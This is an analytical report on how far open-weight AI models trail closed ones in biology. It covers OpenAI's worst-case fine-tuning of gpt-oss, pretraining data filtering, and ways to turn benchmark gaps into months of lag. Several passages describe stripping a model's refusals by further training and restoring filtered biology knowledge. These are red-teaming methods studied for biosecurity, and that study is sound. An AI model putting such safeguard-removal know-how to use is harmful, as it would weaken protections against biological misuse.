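Scores at release measure what an open-weight model can do before anyone modifies it. In 2025 OpenAI gave gpt-oss more biology training and a web browser to see how much its scores would rise. They rose substantially, mostly because the model stopped refusing to answer and could look things up, but they remained below those of OpenAI's closed o3 on three of the company's four main biology tests. Another experiment that year suggests that developers can greatly slow such gains by leaving dangerous biology out of a model's original training data. No developer of a leading open-weight model is known to have filtered its data as strictly.

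### OpenAI's attempt to strengthen gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI published their study on 5 August 2025, and the results contributed to the company's decision to release gpt-oss. They asked whether gpt-oss could do more than existing models, and how much a determined user could improve it after release. Other developers had estimated the harm from an open-weight release by measuring how often the model refused unsafe requests, which is of little use when users can change the model.

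OpenAI wanted to imitate a user with technical skill, suitable training data and at least a million dollars for computing, who still could not build a comparable model from scratch. It trained gpt-oss-120b, the larger version, to stop refusing requests, and trained it further on biology tasks with a web browser. The training material included WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench's CloningScenarios, so higher scores on those two tests would have meant little, and OpenAI tested the model on other questions.

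For comparison, the team ran a version of o3 that does not refuse, along with three open-weight models that it did not train further: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. The table gives the results of the four main tests.

| Test | Task | Human reference | Strengthened gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biorisk Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions about know-how that specialists rarely write down | 80%, from the experts' most common answers | One point above o3; about level with Kimi K2 |
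| ProtocolQA, open-answer version | Find the mistake in a laboratory procedure | 54%, the 80th percentile of experts | Below o3 and the experts; slightly above R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers to questions about biological threats | About 20% | Below o3; about level with all three open-weight models; above the experts |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explain why an experiment went wrong | The 80th percentile of 12 experts | Below o3; clearly above the other open-weight models |

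A model's score at release can be very misleading. On Gryphon Free Response, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the strengthened version scored above the experts. Much of that rise came because the model stopped refusing, which did not require it to learn any biology.

Scores on ProtocolQA were harder to raise. Wallace and colleagues found early on that models trailed experts most in finding mistakes in procedures, so they built extra training examples for this skill. The strengthened model still fell short of the experts. On Biorisk Tacit Knowledge, the team also had the model answer each question many times and took its most common answer, but this did not raise the score.

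### What the browser added

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the model no longer refusing questions and being able to use a browser. The biology training itself seems to have added less, though it was partly meant to make the model better at using the browser. OpenAI had also found earlier that browsing substantially raises scores on biology tests.

How much a browser helps depends on whether the answer is online. A model with a browser could look up the original procedures behind ProtocolQA, so OpenAI blocked certain websites. For TroubleshootingBench, experts wrote down procedures used in their own laboratories that nobody could find online, so a browser could supply only background knowledge. In the cybersecurity half of the study, the model did not try the browser on 74% of tasks, and browsing turned up something useful on only 4%.

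A score with browsing therefore measures both what a model already knows and how well it finds and understands published information. This score is more relevant to misuse, because anyone who runs an open-weight model can connect it to a search engine. But most published scores for recent open-weight models do not include browsing. In *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection AI tested 13 models without tools on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and the three related SecureBio tests. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 would probably score higher with a browser, at least on questions with published answers.

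Closed models can also browse the web. If browsing raised both groups' scores by five points, the gap between them would stay the same, even though the open-weight models would have become more useful, including to people who intend harm. If a tester gave a browser to only one group, the measured gap would partly reflect the browser.

### How much the study rules out

The finding that the strengthened gpt-oss stayed below o3 comes from four tests that OpenAI ran itself. Three were OpenAI's own or built with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, and the fourth was OpenAI's modified version of ProtocolQA, graded by GPT-4o. On the four SecureBio tests, the strengthened model scored about the same as o3 on average. Together, the results place it level with o3 or a little below it.

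OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", its threshold for a model that could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. In July 2025, it treated a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High. The comparison with o3 therefore supports OpenAI's claim that gpt-oss was below that threshold, but it does not show how far gpt-oss trailed the best closed systems in August 2025.

The comparison with other open-weight models was more favourable to gpt-oss because the others had no further training. To estimate what browsing would add to R1, Wallace and colleagues tested Perplexity Deep Research, a search product apparently built on R1. They acknowledge that they underestimated the other models' worst-case capabilities. This strengthens their conclusion that gpt-oss added little, because treating the models equally would probably have narrowed its lead.

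The TroubleshootingBench results fit that conclusion less well. Both the strengthened model and the original gpt-oss scored significantly higher on it than the other open-weight models. The test has only 52 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about seven points. However, it is the hardest of the four to pass from memory because its procedures are unpublished. gpt-oss may have been a larger advance in practical troubleshooting than the overall summary suggests.

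OpenAI's effort was large by most users' standards, and assembling some of the training data took more expertise than a novice would have, but someone could do more. Wallace and colleagues list a fairly small training set and simple software tools among the study's limitations. They also did not try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had removed from the original training data, which might have helped more than practice at answering questions. Because the weights stay public, users can also apply training methods that did not exist in 2025.

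Newer open-weight models have since overtaken gpt-oss. On SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT), gpt-oss-120b came last of the 13 models in Reflection's comparison, almost 13 points behind Beam. The release of gpt-oss now adds little to what users of open-weight models can do. But OpenAI's finding does not carry over to the newer models, because each starts from a higher score and a similar amount of further training could take it past o3.

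Size gives the largest models some protection. Kimi K3, for example, has more than 20 times as many weights as gpt-oss-120b. Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai point out that running and fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) therefore expect this risk to come mainly from well-resourced groups. However, one such group could publish its modified version, and others would then need only the means to run it.

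### Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data

OpenAI tested how far a model could improve when its original training had already covered much biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues studied models that had never seen most of the dangerous material. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on the same amount of text. One model learned from unfiltered data, and the others from data without documents on dual-use biology.

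The filter used a list of about 6,000 scientific terms. Its strict version removed every document that contained at least two of them, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. In the milder version, a small AI model rechecked the flagged documents for the final stage of training and kept those it classified as harmless. Even the setup that needed the most computing added less than 1% to the total for training.

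| WMDP-Bio questions | No filter | Strict filter | Milder filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| The 405 that models can answer from the options alone | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| The other 868 | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| The 1,076 scored without showing the options together | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |

When the models could not compare the options, both filtered models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Their higher scores on the ordinary version probably came partly from test-taking clues. Filtering hardly reduced general ability. The average score on four tests of general knowledge and language was 56.1% without a filter, 55.5% with the strict filter and 57.9% with the milder one.

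O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on scientific papers about the filtered topics, for up to 10,000 steps (adjustments of the weights) and about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best existing safeguards, which developers add after the main training. Earlier safeguards of that kind had consistently failed within several hundred steps. Further training on unrelated text did not change the filtered models' biology scores.

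The effect of filtering training data seems to last because further training has to teach the model the subject. A model trained to refuse still has the knowledge, so a little training can bring it out.

### The limits of filtering

In absolute terms, 300 million tokens is not much. O'Brien and colleagues needed about 17 hours on two high-end chips for their attempts to restore the knowledge, far less than the million-dollar budget OpenAI assumed. They acknowledge that anyone able to do this could continue for a few thousand more steps at little extra cost. They expect good training material to be harder to obtain than computing time. Their own attempts used a collection of 24,453 papers that came with WMDP, and someone who wanted truly dangerous material would have to find experts to assemble it.

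The models were also weak. On the full WMDP-Bio test, even the unfiltered one scored 20 points below Llama 3.1 8B, a slightly larger open-weight model from Meta. Someone looking for help with biology would have no reason to choose a filtered model while better unfiltered ones were available, so filtering by one developer mainly limits what its own release adds to the help already available. The experiment doesn't show whether filtering would work as well in a model a hundred times larger.

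Research on models that learn from protein or genetic sequences instead of ordinary text gives mixed evidence on how well filtering training data works. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that leaving out viral proteins reduced performance on those proteins, and that the reduction was greater in larger models, up to 3 billion weights. But *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that, even without further training, some of the ability that filtering was meant to prevent was still present inside Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences.

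A more basic weakness of filtering is that a model can still use information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with an AI model's help, each based on the summary of a biology paper. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the summary. Adding a safeguard that disrupts a model's processing of dangerous topics made them worse at using the summary, but no safeguard in the study withstood further training and supplied text together. A filtered model with a browser could therefore look up much of what it lacks, if the information is online.

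O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can give a model a search tool can also search without the model, so the model adds little in such cases. This argument is persuasive for simple facts, but less so for papers that a novice could find but not understand. Filtering may work better against the kind of know-how that VCT tests, because searches for it would often find nothing. The experiment did not test this, since all its biology measures were multiple-choice tests of knowledge from papers.

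Developers may be able to go further than filtering. O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on deliberately false biology, but found no clear benefit. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success by suppressing knowledge during the original training. To predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model, their model with 1 billion weights needed over 20 times as much further training as one that had only been filtered. The result is promising but preliminary, because they tested ordinary medicine in a small model.

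### Filtering in released models

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that most leading AI companies do some basic filtering of training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that several developers had mentioned removing harmful content in 2025, including Google for its open-weight Gemma 3. None explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked that it worked.

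OpenAI's gpt-oss is the clearest example of data filtering among well-known open-weight releases. OpenAI cut back several biology datasets and applied the filters for dangerous content that it had built for GPT-4o, but this had little apparent effect on the model's biology scores. One explanation is that a model can learn a fact from the copies that remain after filtering. The *Deep Ignorance* keyword list caught 98% of the relevant documents in a test set, but it also removed many harmless ones.

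Reflection removed duplicates, sexual content and personal data from its data before training Beam, and describes filtering aimed at particular harms as future work. Beam scored highest of the 13 open-weight models on HPCT, and Kimi K3, GLM-5.2, Qwen 3.8 Max and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash were almost level with it. If the developers of those four models used a strict biology filter, it did not prevent the models from learning what HPCT measures. The filtering of training data for Meta's Muse Glimmer, another open-weight model released in 2026, can't be assessed because NVIDIA's page for the model lists its data collection as undisclosed.

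### What a release-day score bounds

A release-day score is a lower limit on what users can get from an open-weight model, because they can run it unchanged. The limit is less informative the more questions the model refuses. gpt-oss refused most of the questions on Gryphon Free Response, so its score there indicates little about its ability.

Further training and web browsing can raise an open-weight model's score, so the score is not an upper limit on what the model can do. OpenAI's study suggests that further biology training adds only modestly to the score of a well-trained model that no longer refuses and has a browser, but this evidence comes from one team's work on one model. A low score is more reassuring if the developer filtered the training data strictly and then tried hard to restore the missing knowledge. Even then, the score does not measure what the model can do with documents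 that a user supplies.

Developers can allow for these gains when they decide whether to publish a model. Tse and colleagues recommend a lower threshold for concern for open-weight models than for closed ones. For example, if a developer considers a model that scores 60 on some test too dangerous to release, and expects users to add up to eight points with training and a browser, it should start to worry at 52. If it has not measured the eight-point gain itself, it should start to worry at an even lower score.

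## Converting score differences into months

Published estimates put the best open-weight models between three and ten months behind closed ones, but nearly all of them are for general ability. The few biology comparisons with usable scores suggest a lag of about four months in 2025. For 2026, the comparisons range from no visible lag on routine laboratory work to at least half a year on rare specialist knowledge. Any figure in months is also imprecise. Closed models improved slowly on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) after early 2025, so a difference of a few points on it can correspond to half a year.

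### The lag formula

Take an open-weight model released on date t that scores s on some test. Its lag is

L = t − T(s)

where T(s) is the release date of the first closed model to score at least s on the same test, run in the same way.

If several open-weight models reach the same score, only the earliest counts towards the group's lag. The others have longer lags because they came out later. For instance, GLM-5.2 and Beam practically tied on SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT), but Beam came out four months later, so its lag is about four months longer.

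yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applies this formula to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several demanding tests of general ability. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026. The first closed model to score that high was GPT-5.4, which came out 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already had a score of 60. The lag of 3.4 months describes how long ago closed models were at GLM-5.2's level. It doesn't predict how long open-weight models will need to reach 60.

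The VCT scores used in the formula should all come from one tester. SecureBio measured 43.8% for o3, released in April 2025, and 52.0% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Its written findings give no open-weight score on the full test, so this example uses an invented open-weight model that comes out in June 2026 and scores 43%. The best closed model before o3 in SecureBio's written results, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored only 37.6%, so o3 was the first to reach 43% and the lag is 14 months.

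Now suppose the model scores 48%. That is more than o3 and less than GPT-5.5, and another closed model may have reached 48% at any time between the two. The lag could be anything from two months to almost 14. Sparse data usually lead to a range of this kind:

t − A ≤ L < t − B

Here A is the release date of the earliest closed model known to score at least s, and B is the last date on which every closed model was known to score below s. The range narrows only when someone tests more of the closed models released between B and A.

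### What a point is worth in months

An analyst can also estimate the missing dates by assuming that the best closed score rose steadily. It rose 8.2 points in the 12 months between o3 and GPT-5.5, or about 0.7 points a month. If the rise was steady, closed models reached 48% around October 2025, and the invented model trails them by eight months.

The same rate converts any error in a score into an error in the lag:

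error in months = error in points / points gained per month

The table applies this to four score differences like those in the VCT results. The last column uses the faster pace of the six months before o3, when the best score rose about 1.7 points a month.

| Difference | Example | At 0.7 points a month | At 1.7 points a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | Beam's lead over Kimi K3 on the text-only questions | 2 months | 1 month |
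| 2.8 points | Standard error of a score near 50% on all 322 questions | 4 months | 2 months |
| 4.8 points | Standard error of a score near 50% on 107 text-only questions | 7 months | 3 months |
| 9 points | Grok 4.1's 61% in xAI's test against GPT-5.5's 52.0% in SecureBio's | 13 months | 5 months |

The 9 points in the last row probably come largely from a difference in test setup, but the lag formula would count them as more than a year of progress. The standard errors matter less when both models answer the same questions, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores, but they apply in full when the models answer different sets, as GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 did.

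The lag in months also depends on how fast closed models improve, so it can change even when nothing about the open-weight models has. The same four-point gap would have equaled a little over two months in early 2025 and about six months a year later. The lag can therefore lengthen because closed models slowed down or shorten because they sped up.

The conversion fails on a saturated test. The best closed score on WMDP-Bio rose from about 87% for o1 to 90.9% for Grok 4.5 in roughly a year and a half, or about 0.2 points a month. At that rate, Meta's 1.8-point margin of error for Llama 4 Maverick equals around nine months of progress.

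The group with more models in the comparison tends to benefit more from chance. The first model to reach a score has often scored a little above its true ability, and a larger group has more chances to include such a model. Suppose five closed models and two open-weight ones are equally good, and each measured score varies around the true value with a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the best closed score will be about 3.5 points too high and the best open-weight score about 1.7 points too high. At the recent pace of improvement on VCT, that 1.8-point difference would look like a lag of two to three months.

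### Indices that combine many tests

Combining many tests averages out some of this noise. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, does this in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its method paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), describes how to "stitch" separate tests into one scale, even though no model has taken all of them. The method is item response theory applied to whole tests instead of single questions:

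expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A computer program finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the available scores at once.

A small example shows how the stitching works. Suppose a is 1 and an easy test has a difficulty of 0. An old model scores 50% on it, so the model's capability is also 0. A newer model scores 88% on the easy test, so its capability is 2. It scores only 27% on a hard test, so that test's difficulty is 3. The newest model takes only the hard test and scores 50%, so its capability is also 3. The old and newest models are now on the same scale, although they never took the same test. The gap between them depends entirely on the one model that took both tests, so an error in that model's scores would shift the hard test's difficulty and the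 newest model's capability.

Epoch's score units are arbitrary, set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of the AI models that academic papers evaluate. Epoch first rescales each test so that random guessing earns zero. If a model has several results on a test, for example with different amounts of reasoning, Epoch uses the best one. Using the best result is sensible for measuring what a model can do, but it slightly favors models that more people have tested.

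The ECI is a poor guide to how well models do in biology. Its tests cover coding, mathematics, agentic tasks (work that a model carries out over many steps), general knowledge and writing, with no separate group for biology. It also gives each model a single score, so a model that is excellent at programming and mediocre at virology scores somewhere in between.

SecureBio's dashboard has a Bio Capabilities Index built on the same method. It should suit this purpose much better, because SecureBio runs every model in the same configuration and its scores go back more than three years. The method can also place a text-only model such as gpt-oss on the scale using the tests it can take. Refusals would still lower closed models' positions unless SecureBio corrected for them. SecureBio did not convert the difference between open-weight and closed models into months in its announcement of the index.

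### The published estimates

Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones on the ECI by an average of three months from 2023 to October 2025, with a gap of about 7 points. It puts the lag since January 2026 at four months and the gap at 8 points.

Epoch compares those 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart. By that measure, the lag would be twice Epoch's figure. Another company's closed model may have reached GPT-5.5's level earlier, which would explain part of the discrepancy. Epoch's rule for deciding when a model has caught up probably explains more. According to Stephen Turner's newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*, Epoch counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of bootstrap samples. A bootstrap recalculates the index many times from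 randomly resampled data to estimate how much the result could vary.

Under this rule, an open-weight model can count as having caught up while its estimated score is still clearly lower. If the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of 2 points, the open-weight model can be 3.3 points behind and still pass. Scores rose by one point a month from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, and at that pace the 3.3-point allowance would shorten the measured lag by more than three months. Requiring the open-weight model to score higher in half of the samples would give a longer and more natural estimate of the lag.

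In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates from other organisations' data that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to eight months. The four-month figure comes from an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis index. The eight-month figure, which AISI calls an upper bound, comes from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of task a model can complete half the time. To explain the difference, AISI suggests that developers of trailing models may tune them more for well-known tests, or that open-weight models may have more trouble with long tasks. AISI has tested models extensively on biology, but it did not use those results for this estimate.

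An independent analysis of 17 tests from 2026, based mostly on data that Epoch collected, supports the suspicion about well-known tests. It records when a closed model first passed each of a series of scores, usually five percentage points apart, and how long an open-weight model took to do the same. The lag was about four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Contamination could explain the difference, as could deliberate training on the kinds of question that popular tests contain. But testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose faults can lower the scores and make the lag look longer.

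If biology follows this pattern, a lag calculated from WMDP-Bio, whose questions anyone can download, will be shorter than one calculated from SecureBio's non-public tests. The 17 tests include some science questions but no dedicated biology test, so they can't show whether biology follows the pattern.

In its article about the refusal benchmark BioTIER, SecureBio writes that closed models are ahead "by around 4 months". The sentence appears in a discussion of biological safeguards and gives no source, but the figure is almost certainly not a biology estimate. In the accompanying paper, Marshall and colleagues support the same point by citing Epoch's May 2026 finding of a four-month lag on the ECI. BioTIER could not have produced an estimate of capability because it measures only whether models answer.

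Epoch AI's results in narrower fields are a reason not to apply the general figure to biology. Its *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. AISI found a lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity using its own tests.

| Source | Lag | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average | General ability (ECI) |
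| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | 4 months on average | General ability (ECI) |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2025 | 4 months | General ability (Artificial Analysis index) |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2025 | Up to 8 months | Length of tasks, mostly in software |
| Independent analysis, 2026 | 4–6 months | General tests with public questions |
| Independent analysis, 2026 | 8–10 months | General tests with private questions |
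| Epoch AI, September 2026 | About 7 months | Reasoning about photographs |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Cybersecurity |

### GLM-5.2, one model with several lags

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and the many tests people ran on it show how much the lag depends on the measure. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that the model could match models like Claude Opus 4.8, then only weeks old, at agentic work. Z.ai placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests.

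The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a longer lag. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combines 15 benchmarks across 35 models, using a simpler version of item response theory in which every question has the same discrimination. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the best open-weight model at its release, with overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2 from December 2025. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers, so faults at an outside hosting company can't explain the longer lag. It also checked its setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's published results.

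| Measure | Tester | Closed model of similar ability | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard coding tests | Z.ai | Between Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) and Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | 1–2 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | Artificial Analysis; lag calculated by yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| Cybersecurity | CAISI | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| Overall ability | CAISI | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |

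None of these rows measures biology. CAISI did ask GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, but only to test its safeguards. The model answered more of them, and in more detail, than the US models. CAISI states that this test "assesses compliance and detail, not accuracy", so a wrong answer could score as well as a correct one.

Two of CAISI's science tests contain some biology alongside physics and chemistry, but CAISI does not report the biology questions separately. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 tied on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, with scores of 91.4% and 90.9%. On FrontierScience, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and the closed models scored between 79% and 83%. The difference was far larger on an unpublished software test that CAISI wrote, where GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. These results fit the pattern that open-weight models look closest to closed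 ones on public, exam-style questions.

The only published estimate that mentions biology comes from SaferAI, a safety non-profit. It found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cybersecurity and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which relies on a TechCrunch report. Both closed models came out in April 2026, two months before GLM-5.2. If GLM-5.2 was weaker than either of them, its lag was more than two months.

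The estimate can't support much more than that, because The Next Web names neither the biology tests nor the scores, and it gives one figure for both biology and cybersecurity, where the gaps may differ. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of the cybersecurity tasks that SaferAI could not complete that part of the comparison. GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks, so refusals cannot have lowered its own biology result.

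### Closed models that the public cannot use

The formula uses release dates, but a closed model exists before its developer releases it. For example, SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in early April 2026, before the public could use it. Turner cites Epoch's own warning that companies hold back their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons, and concludes that four months is probably too low.

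Suppose a company finishes a closed model in January and releases it in July, and an open-weight model matches it in September. The lag is two months measured from release and eight months measured from completion. If companies begin to hold models back for longer, the lag measured from release will shrink even if open-weight developers aren't catching up.

CAISI's results include Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected users. It scored 57.2% on a test of exploiting software flaws, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 21.4% for GLM-5.2. Comparing only publicly available models would have left out almost half of the gap between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.2.

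An example in biology is GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's life sciences model, which is available to vetted developers of biodefence tools and selected government partners. If it is better at virology than GPT-5.5, the best closed score in biology is higher than the public comparisons show. VCT results for GPT-Rosalind would help determine whether it is better.

The starting date for measuring the lag depends on the purpose. The closed model's public release is the right start for measuring how long the public could use an ability through a closed service before it became available to anyone without safeguards. The date when defenders first learned of the ability, which may be during a test before release, is better for estimating how much time they have to prepare. Holding back a closed model gives them more time only if the company tells someone what the model can do.

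Open-weight models also have more than one possible date, and for misuse the relevant one is when anyone can download the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai had limited GLM-5.3 to selected security partners under a tiered access programme. Reflection published Beam's weights 11 days after it announced the model. A difference of 11 days hardly matters when the lag is six months, but it would be a large part of a one-month lag.

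### The biology lag from 2023 to 2026

Biology scores from before 2025 allow only a rough comparison. In the first WMDP results, GPT-4 scored higher on biology than Yi-34B, the better of the two open-weight models tested. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and Yi-34B in November, so Yi-34B was at least seven months behind. The lag could be longer, because an earlier closed model might have reached Yi-34B's 76.3%. The lag for open-weight models as a group could be shorter, if an untested one had reached that score sooner.

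The evidence is weakest for 2024. Justen's tests of 27 models would be a good basis for calculating the gap in months, but his main findings are about how the models compare with human experts. The UK AI Security Institute found that the gap in general ability narrowed for a year and a half until January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. The gap in biology may have narrowed too, but no published series of biology scores shows it.

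Three comparisons from 2025 give similar lags. Llama 4 Maverick roughly matched o1 on WMDP-Bio four months after o1's release, although different testers ran the two models. OpenAI's strengthened version of gpt-oss came out a little under four months after o3 and scored about the same on the average of four SecureBio tests. The gpt-oss comparison is the most reliable of the three, but the strengthened model had a browser and extra biology training, so the ordinary gpt-oss would have been further behind.

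DeepSeek's R1-0528 came out six weeks after o3 and scored about three to five points lower on the same four tests. If the average on those tests was rising as fast as VCT scores did before o3, closed models would have reached R1-0528's level two or three months before o3. That would make the total lag three to four months.

For 2026 the answer varies by test:

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model for comparison | Lag |
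|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (routine laboratory work) | Kimi K3, mid-2026, 59.3% | GPT-5.5, April 2026, 56.2% | None visible |
| HPCT (dangerous pathogens) | GLM-5.2, June 2026, 60.7% | GPT-5.5, April 2026, 64.7% | At least 2 months |
| World Class Bio (rare specialist knowledge) | Kimi K3, mid-2026, 47.9% | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025, 63.2% on the questions it answered | At least 6 months |
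| VCT | GLM-5.2, June 2026, 56.4% on text-only V2 questions | No published score on the same questions | Unknown |

All the open-weight scores come from *Beam Model Technical Report* and all the closed ones from SecureBio, so each row compares scores from two different testers. GPT-5.2 Pro refused some of the World Class Bio questions, but its score would still be about 53% if they all counted as wrong, so that row doesn't depend on how it would have answered them. The comparison in that row is only fair if both testers marked free-form answers about equally strictly.

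The HPCT row is much more sensitive to refusals. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the 65% of questions it answered. If that score reflects its ability on the whole test, the minimum lag rises from two months to more than three. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, also scored higher, but on fewer than a tenth of the questions. Counting that score would raise the minimum to about 13 months. A score on ten questions is weak evidence, but one decision about how to treat refusals can change a lag by almost a year.

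These figures do not establish a trend, because they come from different tests. The seven-month lag for 2023 and one of the estimates for 2025 come from WMDP-Bio. The figures for 2026 come from harder tests, on which a model of the same relative standing would probably have a longer lag. The lag in biology may have shortened between 2023 and 2025, as it did for general ability. It is unclear whether it has changed since, because the lag of at least six months on rare knowledge and the absence of a lag on routine laboratory work would support opposite conclusions.

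Comparing scores on the same test across years would be more informative. OpenAI's and SecureBio's results both include World Class Bio. If OpenAI published separate World Class Bio scores for o3, gpt-oss and R1-0528, readers could check whether open-weight models already trailed by more on rare knowledge in 2025.

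## Open-weight and closed models on biology tasks that need software tools

The biology lags for 2023 to 2026 come from question-and-answer tests. But in much of modern biology, a researcher runs a specialised program, checks the output and feeds it into the next program. A model can do this work as an agent if it has software for running commands, opening files and searching the web. On short jobs, the results range from no visible gap to a lag of at least eight months, but many results are missing because closed models refused tasks. On longer jobs, question-and-answer tests probably understate the lag, though the best evidence for this comes from cybersecurity.

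### RAND's test of biological software

Lee, Worland and colleagues tested seven models for RAND in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (2026). Three were open-weight (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6) and four were closed (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). All came out in April 2026 except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out in February. If open-weight models trail closed ones by several months, they should score lower than closed models of the same age on a test hard enough to show the difference.

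The study began with 61 questions about which program suits a given task. Each question came in two forms, with and without a list of 53 programs, and the agents could search the web. On the 32 questions that gave no wider context for the task, six of the seven models scored above 80% when they had the list, and Lee and colleagues saw no appreciable difference between open-weight and closed models. However, a score of 80% on 32 questions has a standard error of seven points, so a moderate gap could go unnoticed.

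The other 29 questions described a research goal that carried some risk, and many scores fell to roughly 30% to 70%. Closed models lost many points by refusing to answer, which open-weight models rarely did. Refusals explain only part of the fall, since models that answered almost everything also did worse. These questions may also have been harder.

RAND's team then installed two programs and asked the agents for a basic demonstration of each. One program predicts the effects of mutations in viral proteins, which can help vaccine developers, and the other designs new proteins. Each agent had ten attempts at every version of a task.

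Many of the models that agreed to use the mutation program succeeded often. But Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which the researchers expected to be among the strongest, mostly refused or were blocked by their developers' filters. On one of the two viral proteins, neither model completed any attempts. That left Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 as the only closed models to compare with the three open-weight ones.

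The study's fairest comparison is the version of the protein-design task that used a fluorescent protein, because that protein is harmless. Only Opus 4.7 refused any attempts at this version, and only in one of two software setups. The open-weight models were competitive with the closed ones and made similar mistakes. Grok 4.3 did worse than the others, often because it wrongly concluded that the computer was not powerful enough and gave up.

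This result does not show that the two groups design proteins equally well. Lee and colleagues point out that the task covered only basic operations and was too easy to reveal a gap in design ability. Ten attempts is also a small sample, so a model that succeeds in nine of them could have a true success rate anywhere from about 56% to over 99%.

The biosecurity newsletter *Five Things* (July 5, 2026) called GLM-5.1 the most successful model in the study. The study can't show that GLM-5.1 is the most capable, because two of the strongest models refused much of the work.

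### ABC-Bench

SecureBio's *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) set more demanding tasks and compared two open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, with six closed models. The three tasks were to design DNA fragments that a laboratory could join together, program a liquid-handling robot, and complete a dual-use task related to safety checks on DNA orders. Agents could earn partial credit on these tasks. The scores leave out refused attempts, so they have the same weakness as other refusal-corrected scores.

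| Model | Access | DNA planning | Robot programming | Dual-use task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Closed | 96% | 51% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed | 71% (refused 52%) | 93% | Refused 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 70% (refused 50%) | 100% | Refused all |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 100% (refused 58%) | 90% | Refused all |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 94% | 100% | 78% |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 91% (refused 28%) | 73% (refused 10%) | Refused all |
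| Qwen3.5 | Open-weight | 76% | 57% | 57% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open-weight | 75% | 73% | 44% |
| Human experts (mean) | – | 33% | 20% | 22% |

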